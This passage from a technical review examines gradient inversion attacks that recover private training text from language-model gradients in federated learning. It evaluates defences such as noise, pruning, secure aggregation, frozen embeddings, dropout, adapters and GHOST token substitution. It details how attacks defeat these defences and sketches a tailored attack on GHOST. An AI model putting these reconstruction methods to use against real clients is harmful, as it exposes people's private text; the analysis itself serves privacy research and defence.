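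If the client trains BERT's embedding table, pruning that table's gradient also does little to hide which words were in the text. A word stays visible as long as at least one of the 768 numbers in its row is not zero. If the client removes 99% of the entries at random, the chance that a given word's whole row disappears is 0.99⁷⁶⁸, or about 1 in 2,250.

Noise hides the list of words better, because it makes every row of the embedding gradient non-zero. But an attacker could still pick out words with large enough gradients by measuring the length of each row. When σ is 0.01, a row of pure noise has an average length of about 0.277, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. If a word's true gradient has a length of 0.15, noise brings its row to about 0.315, more than five standard deviations above the average for pure noise.

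Heavy pruning may hurt performance less than the CoLA results suggest. Both studies of CoLA trained for only two epochs. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* kept training until the model had stopped improving for five epochs. With 99% of the gradient entries pruned, BERT-base's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92% to 90%, and GPT-2 was no worse at predicting emails. The datasets differ, but longer training probably makes up for much of what pruning removes from each step. Pruning still doesn't protect the text from an attacker who zeroes the same entries in their own gradients.

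### Noise and rounding against the subspace attacks

DAGER tests whether token vectors lie in the space spanned by the gradient's columns, and a tiny amount of noise makes this test fail.

In the earlier example with three-number embeddings, the private tokens were (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the gradient had the columns (2, −1, 1) and (1, 3, 4). Suppose noise changes the columns to (2, −1, 1.02) and (1, 3, 3.99). The plane through them tilts slightly, so the private tokens are now about 0.004 and 0.003 away from it. The wrong token (1, 2, 0) is 1.7 away. An attacker who accepts only distances below 0.00001 rejects all three tokens, even though the private tokens are still much closer to the plane than the wrong one.

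Kalikman and colleagues found this failure when they compared DAGER with TIGER, which needs no cut-off. They added Gaussian noise to the gradients of Gemma-3-4B for passages of 16 tokens. DAGER's ROUGE-1 fell to zero at every noise level they tried. TIGER's ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Passages per batch | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.00005 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
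| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 63.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 54.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER's zeros probably reflect its cut-off more than the noise. Kalikman and colleagues kept the original cut-off of 0.00001 for the first layer and don't mention adjusting it for noise. With a looser cut-off, DAGER might recover some text, but it would also accept more wrong tokens.

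TIGER handles noise well on single passages but much less well on batches, even when both contain the same number of tokens. At σ = 0.00005, it scored 91.2 on one passage of 128 tokens but only 39.7 on eight passages of 16 tokens. Kalikman and colleagues suggest that a long passage gives the left-to-right search more correct text to build on.

Noise reduces recovery even more on encoders. On EmbeddingGemma, a σ of 0.00001 cut TIGER's ROUGE-1 on single passages from 90.8 to 48.1. With 16 passages, the score fell from 60.3 to 22.3, slightly below LAMP's 22.9. LAMP scored about the same on 16 passages with and without noise, so common words may make up much of what both attacks recovered at this level.

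Kalikman and colleagues describe their results as the first successful reconstructions in settings defended by differential privacy. This claim is too strong because they report no clipping and no ε. They also stopped at a σ of 0.001, although their fine-tuning test showed that Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely drops until σ exceeds 0.01. A client could therefore add ten times as much noise as the highest level they attacked, with little loss of accuracy. This might well be enough to stop TIGER on batches of eight, where its score had already fallen to 19.4.

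Rounding has a similar effect to light noise. The bfloat16 format, which is common in training, stores each number in 16 bits, with a rounding error of up to about 0.4%. With gradients in this format, DAGER again recovered nothing, while TIGER's ROUGE-1 on batches of four fell only from 99.1 to 94.5 on Gemma-3-4B and from 72.2 to 65.5 on EmbeddingGemma. DLG had also recovered images from gradients rounded to 16 bits, so a client that uses 16-bit numbers to save bandwidth cannot rely on them for privacy.

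Pruning should also defeat DAGER, because setting single entries to zero moves the columns out of the space. If the client zeroes the last entry of (2, −1, 1), the third number is no longer the sum of the first two. Yet *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* reports that DAGER did equally well after the client pruned 99% of the gradient. On Enron emails, its ROUGE-1 was 100 on GPT-2 and 90 on Llama-3-8B, both with and without pruning. This is hard to reconcile with how the attack works and with its collapse under tiny amounts of noise. One possible explanation is that the code did not prune the matrices that DAGER reads.

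## Training choices that limit what a gradient reveals

A client can limit what its gradient reveals by averaging it over more sentences, training fewer weights or training on different words. These choices change how the gradient is computed, while noise and pruning change it afterward. Many clients already make some of these choices to save memory or bandwidth.

### Larger batches

Averaging the gradient over more sentences gives the attacker more words to recover and reduces each sentence's share of the gradient. On CoLA with BERT-base, TAG's ROUGE-1 falls from 78.9 for single sentences to about 56 for batches of four.

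Gupta and colleagues found a steeper drop when they ran DLG and TAG on GPT-2 with longer sentences. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 followed by ROUGE-2.

| Sentences per batch | WikiText-103: DLG | WikiText-103: TAG | Enron: DLG | Enron: TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 0 | 39 / 15 | 4 / 0 | 46 / 20 |
| 4 | 5 / 0 | 13 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 17 / 3 |
| 16 | 6 / 0 | 10 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 32 | 6 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 0 |

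DLG fails here even on single sentences, so its scores can't be used to judge the effect of batch size. In a separate test, it recovered a sentence only when the search started from a copy of it with one or two words wrong. TAG loses most of its success by a batch size of four. It still finds 10% of the words in larger batches, but these may be little more than common words and punctuation.

GRAB works much better on batches. With frozen embeddings and dropout on, Feng and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 87.7 for one CoLA sentence, 75.2 for four, 54.9 for 32 and 39.7 for 128. ROUGE-2 fell from 64.3 to 13.6 over the same range. Their scoring favors the attack because it compares each true sentence with every recovered one and keeps the best match, so one recovered sentence can count several times.

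GRAB also doesn't require the labels or the length of every sentence. When Feng and colleagues withheld the labels and all lengths except the longest, ROUGE-1 changed by no more than 2.5 points for any batch size from 2 to 32. ROUGE-2 usually improved, probably because the attack could then set where each sentence ended.

Even a weak attack on large batches can reveal a lot over the course of training. Gupta and colleagues ran FILM repeatedly on batches of 16 sentences and counted a sentence as leaked if its ROUGE-L was above 25. About half of the runs produced a leaked sentence. A client with 200,000 sentences sends 12,500 gradients at this batch size in one pass through its data, so running the attack once on each gradient would recover parts of roughly 6,000 sentences.

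Recovering more text from each batch is harder. After 100 runs per batch, FILM had recovered about a third of the sentences by this standard, but only 7% of its outputs met it. An attacker without the true text would have to pick out those seven from 100 fluent candidates.

### Local steps and the client's optimiser

With federated averaging, the attacker sees only the sum of several local steps. LAMP's result with four local steps suggests that this protects the text little better than a batch of four does.

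The learning rate determines how much the weights change between steps. For instance, a client might train the one-layer model with weights 0.5 and 0.25 and a bias of zero, first on (2, −1) and then on (0, 3). Both examples start with an error of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the error on the second example to 0.6, so its gradient is 20% larger than an attacker who ignores the local steps would expect. With a rate of 0.001, the difference is 0.2%.

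An attacker can also simulate the local steps on the dummy data and match the final weights. That takes more computation, and the attacker has to know or guess the number of steps and which sentences the client used in each.

Raising the learning rate to make the steps harder to undo could help an attacker instead. Gupta and colleagues found that FILM recovered slightly more text from models trained with a higher initial rate. Varying the amount of training data from 5,000 to 200,000 sentences made little difference.

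The optimiser may matter more than the number of steps. These attacks assume that the client moves its weights in proportion to the gradient, but Gupta and colleagues note that people usually train language models with Adam. Adam divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size. On the first step from a fresh start, that estimate is the size of the entry itself, so almost every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction varies:

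Δwᵢ ≈ −η · sign(gᵢ)

A client that sends weights after one such step has in effect applied sign compression. This should defeat a strict subspace test, because taking the signs of a low-rank matrix usually destroys its low rank. But without weight decay, it doesn't hide the word list, because the embedding rows of absent words don't move. An attacker can also match signs, as Wu and colleagues did when they adapted TAG to compressed gradients.

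### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' gradients without seeing any individual gradient. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every weight. One client adds it to its gradient and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5 for one weight. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 3, and B and C share 4. The first client in each pair adds and the second subtracts:

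- A sends 0.2 + 7 + 3 = 10.2
- B sends −0.1 − 7 + 4 = −3.1
- C sends 0.5 − 3 − 4 = −6.5

The three messages add up to 0.6, the sum of the original values. Practical schemes do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so a single message looks completely random.

Gupta and colleagues write that cryptographic methods such as encrypting gradients can guarantee security against these attacks, but often slow down training and need a special setup. The guarantee covers each client's gradient but not what can be learned from their sum. For example, if every client trains its embedding table, zero rows in the sum still show which words no client used.

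For a gradient attack, summing the clients' gradients has the same effect as training on one large batch. That would stop TAG but not every later attack, since Shrikanth and colleagues recovered whole sentences from a gradient averaged over four clients. The attacker also can't tell which client wrote a recovered sentence unless the text identifies the client.

Secure aggregation protects clients less if the server colludes with some of them or invents fake ones, because the server can subtract the gradients it already knows. If ten clients train on four sentences each and only two are honest, the server has to attack a batch of only eight sentences. If only one is honest, the server has that client's exact gradient. With just two clients, each can subtract its own gradient from the total and attack the other. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop a server that sends out corrupted weights,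 since Fowl and colleagues designed their attack for updates that cover thousands of tokens.

Feng and colleagues also tested GRAB with five clients, and in most cases it did slightly better than with one client. With one sentence per client, its ROUGE-1 was 91.8. That is far above its score on a batch of five, so the attacker presumably saw the victim's own gradient. If so, the test doesn't measure how well aggregation protects text.

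### Freezing the embeddings

A client that freezes the embedding table sends no gradient for it, so FILM has no word list to start from. Gupta and colleagues proposed this defence against their own attack and measured how much it raises GPT-2's perplexity (lower is better).

| Text | From scratch, trained embeddings | From scratch, frozen | Pretrained, trained embeddings | Pretrained, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
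| WikiText-103 | 27.31 | 118.69 | 11.40 | 11.48 |
| Enron | 15.16 | 69.17 | 7.09 | 7.30 |

Freezing the word vectors severely hurts the performance of a model trained from scratch, because the vectors stay random. A pretrained model already has good vectors, so freezing them reduces its performance very little. On WikiText-103, even the mildest noise or pruning that Gupta and colleagues tested reduced performance more than freezing did.

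They write that earlier attacks on small batches also depend on recovering the word list, but they wrongly include DLG, which matches the whole gradient and never reads the list. With the embedding table frozen, DLG can still match the rest of the gradient, and GRAB recovered most of the words in single sentences. DAGER and TIGER don't use the embedding gradient at all.

The client must also freeze any other weights that reveal words directly. GPT-2 uses the same table to read and predict tokens, so freezing it covers both uses. Models such as Pythia have a separate output table, and Shrikanth and colleagues used its gradient to find out which word came next. A client that freezes only the input table still sends that gradient.

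Freezing embeddings is worth doing whenever the client starts from a pretrained model, because it removes the leak that is most reliable and easiest to compute. An attacker can still run a search for the text.

### Dropout

In Feng and colleagues' tests, DLG, TAG and LAMP all recovered less text once the client switched on dropout and froze its embeddings.

GRAB treats the pattern of switched-off units as another unknown, an idea Feng and colleagues took from an attack on image transformers. It starts with a random pattern at the client's dropout rate. An attacker who doesn't know the rate can guess 0.1, the usual choice. GRAB then adjusts each value in the pattern between 0 (off) and 1 (on) along with the dummy embeddings.

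Dropout adds many unknowns. BERT-base applies it to two outputs in each of its 12 layers. For a nine-token sentence, that means 165,888 on-or-off values, 24 times as many as the numbers in the dummy embeddings. But this is only 0.2% of the number of gradient entries left after freezing the embeddings, so the attacker still has far more measurements than unknowns.

On single CoLA sentences with BERT-base, learning the pattern raised GRAB's ROUGE-1 from 76.9 to 87.7. LAMP's l2 plus l1 version, which uses the same distance as GRAB but ignores dropout, scored 63.8. These are the scores on BERT-large, with settings based on those that Balunović and colleagues had tuned for that model:

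| Attack | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DLG | 51.4 | 7.5 |
| TAG | 61.1 | 8.0 |
| LAMP, l2 plus l1 | 70.9 | 25.1 |
| LAMP, cosine | 76.4 | 34.3 |
| GRAB, ignoring dropout | 64.6 | 29.3 |
| GRAB, learning the pattern | 84.8 | 50.2 |

With dropout on, TAG's ROUGE-1 score on BERT-large is ten points higher than DLG's. The two scores were almost identical with dropout off, though that test used a different sample of CoLA sentences. The l1 term in TAG's loss may help more with dropout on, because dropped units cause large errors in some gradient entries even at the true sentence, and l1 gives large errors less weight than l2 does. The evidence is limited to three runs, in which DLG's score had a standard deviation of 5 points.

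With its default settings, LAMP's cosine version scored only 17.3 on BERT-large, which Feng and colleagues attributed to the larger number of dropout layers. After tuning, the attack scored 76.4 with the same dropout, so most of the apparent protection came from the attack's poor default settings.

GRAB could still recover much of the text after Feng and colleagues raised the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.4. The higher rate also left the model no better than chance, with its Matthews correlation after two epochs falling from 0.77 to 0.

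On batches, GRAB did better with dropout on and embeddings frozen than in the easier benchmark setting. Its ROUGE-1 was 75.2 rather than 61.9 on batches of four sentences, and 54.9 rather than 31.9 on batches of 32. This may be because the extra adjustable values help the search move past points where it would otherwise get stuck, but that is a guess.

Feng and colleagues call their conditions practical, and these conditions are closer to ordinary training than those in earlier tests. However, the researchers still simulated the clients, used public sentences and gave the attacker an exact gradient from every training step. A phone keyboard trained with federated averaging and secure aggregation would combine obstacles that these experiments test separately or not at all.

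### Adapters and partial gradients

Clients often lack the resources to train a large model in full, so they freeze it and train adapters, which are small modules inserted between its layers. A typical adapter shrinks each token's vector to a bottleneck dimension, applies an activation function and expands the result to the original size. Sending gradients for so few weights looks safer than sending the full gradient.

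Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attack this setup with a method called UTR. It extends the division that recovers the input of a single linear layer. Let vᵢ be the vector of token i as it enters the adapter, and δᵢⱼ the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron j's output before activation. Dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives

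∇Wⱼ / ∇bⱼ = Σᵢ δᵢⱼ vᵢ / Σᵢ δᵢⱼ

Chen and colleagues write the result as a sum of the vectors that activate the neuron, which leaves out the weights δᵢⱼ. The mistake doesn't affect the attack, because the sum lies in the space spanned by the token vectors with or without the weights. UTR works in two stages.

1. It takes the gradient of an adapter placed directly after the embedding layer, computes the space spanned by these mixtures, and keeps every vocabulary token whose vector lies in it. This gives a word list even though the embedding table is frozen.
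2. It builds sentences from the list one word at a time. It discards candidates that look ungrammatical or incoherent, and checks the rest against the space from the next adapter, whose inputs depend on context.

UTR had ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores of at least 99 for batches of up to eight sentences on BERT, GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-7B. With batches of 128, it still scored 100 on film reviews with Qwen and on CoLA sentences with GPT2-Large. On GPT2-Large, however, its recovery of film reviews fell from near-perfect at 32 per batch to zero at 64.

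A limit that Chen and colleagues give for their attack seems to explain this collapse better than GPT-2's one-directional attention, which they suggest as the cause. The mixtures span at most as many dimensions as the bottleneck has neurons, which is 640 for GPT2-Large in these tests. Thirty-two reviews contain roughly 600 to 700 words, which is close to that limit, and 64 contain about twice as many.

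By the same reasoning, some of the perfect scores are higher than they should be. The 128 CoLA sentences contain about 990 words, and 128 reviews on Qwen contain about 2,500 to 2,700, against a bottleneck of 2,048. Repeated words reduce the count in the first stage but hardly in the second, where a word's vector depends on its context. A loose cut-off may partly explain the high scores, since Chen and colleagues found that it kept scores high on large batches. The grammar check is also puzzling, because about 30% of CoLA's sentences are ungrammatical.

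The comparison with earlier attacks is also weak. The scores in UTR's paper for LAMP, and for DAGER on BERT, match those *DAGER* reports for full fine-tuning, often to the decimal, so they appear to be copied rather than measured on adapters. Chen and colleagues write that DAGER fails completely on a frozen model, but it scores zero only on Qwen. They also used only the first two layers of each model because of limited memory.

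The basic leak is still convincing because it follows from the algebra. A client can reduce it with a narrower bottleneck, such as shrinking BERT's 768 numbers to 96, which limits the first stage to 96 independent tokens. The client can also leave out the adapter after the embeddings, which would remove UTR's word list, but on a decoder the attacker could still test the whole vocabulary one position at a time, as DAGER does.

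Clipping the adapter gradients and adding noise stopped UTR at a noise multiplier of 2, a level Chen and colleagues consider unusable. But they measured accuracy only at multipliers of 0.0001 and 10, where it was 81% and 69%, so it is unclear how much accuracy drops at 2.

UTR doesn't apply directly to LoRA, another popular way to train few weights. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. If z is a token's vector and δ the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the token contributes

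∂L/∂A = Bᵀδzᵀ and ∂L/∂B = δ(Az)ᵀ

In LoRA, the matrix B normally starts at zero, so A's gradient is zero in the first round, and B's gradient contains each token's input vector z only as the product Az. At the common rank of 8, Az has eight numbers. A subspace test on one of these gradient matrices stops working once a text has about eight independent tokens, because the space is then full or too small to contain them all.

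Rank-8 LoRA on the query and value weights of BERT-base provides 294,912 gradient entries for gradient matching once both low-rank matrices are training, 43 times the number of unknowns in a nine-token sentence. Meerza and colleagues designed FedSpy-LLM partly for clients that share such small updates.

Which weights are trained matters more than how many. DAGER needs only the query gradients of the first two attention layers, about 1% of BERT-base's weights. Feng and colleagues suggest training only the added classification layer and protecting its gradient with noise or clipping. Without that protection, the gradient for one sentence still reveals the 768 numbers that enter the classifier. These are too few to determine nine free embeddings, but an attacker can run a guessed sentence through the model and check whether it produces the same numbers.

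### Training on substitute words

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* presents a defence called GHOST. It replaces every token before training, so even a perfect attack recovers the wrong words.

For each token in the vocabulary, GHOST lists the 70 tokens with the closest embeddings and removes those likely to mean the same thing, such as other forms of the same word. For each position in a sentence, it then picks the remaining substitute that changes the model's internal vectors least. In one example, GHOST turns "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" into "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions".

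On Enron emails, GHOST lowered DAGER's ROUGE-1 from 100 to 4 on GPT-2 and from 90 to 7 on Llama-3-8B. DAGER may well have recovered the substitute text perfectly, since that text itself scores only 3 and 8 against the original on these models. GHOST's protection therefore depends on whether an attacker can get from the substitutes back to the original.

The GHOST paper tests this with five attacks that assume full knowledge of the defence and the substitute text. Four replace each token separately, for instance with the possible original that has the most similar embedding. The fifth uses similar public data to train a language model to turn substitute text back into ordinary text. The highest ROUGE-1 across all models and datasets was 29, and the highest ROUGE-2 was 10.

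The failure of three defences for images gives reason to expect stronger attacks. Soteria alters the gradient of one layer, ATS transforms images before training, and PRECODE adds a layer with random sampling. The 2021 Bayesian study of gradient leakage defeated all three with attacks tailored to them, especially early in training. Against Soteria, the attacker could ignore the altered layer. Balunović and colleagues cite such results when they write that heuristic defences lack guarantees and fail against stronger attacks.

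An attack tailored to GHOST could exploit the way it substitutes tokens. If each token has at most about 70 substitutes, each substitute has on average at most about 70 possible originals. An attacker could search these originals using a beam search and a language model, favouring sentences whose internal vectors are close to those of the substitute text, because GHOST deliberately keeps them close. None of the five attacks compares these vectors.

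The paper's theory doesn't rule out such an attack. Its privacy theorem puts an upper limit on how much the gradients of the original and substitute text can differ, but a defence would need a lower limit. Even a lower limit would protect only against attacks that treat the two gradients as the same, not against one that first recovers the substitutes.

The loss of accuracy varies a lot between models. On SST-2 film reviews, BERT-base fell from 92% to 82% and one version of DeBERTa from 94% to 69%, while a larger DeBERTa lost only two points. Choosing substitutes at random instead of by their effect on the model lowered BERT-base's accuracy to 63%, so the selection step preserves useful information.

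For models that generate text, GHOST raised GPT-2's perplexity on Enron emails from 11.1 to 19.1 and Llama-2-13B's perplexity on news from about 3.3 to 58.7. The true loss in quality may be larger, because the perplexities look unreliable. Llama-2-7B's reported perplexity on the emails before fine-tuning was 7.4 million, although guessing uniformly among its 32,000 tokens would give 32,000. The evaluation may have included padding, the filler tokens added to shorter texts to make all texts the same length. A fine-tuned model quickly learns to predict padding, which would lower the perplexity with and without GHOST and hide part of the difference on real words.
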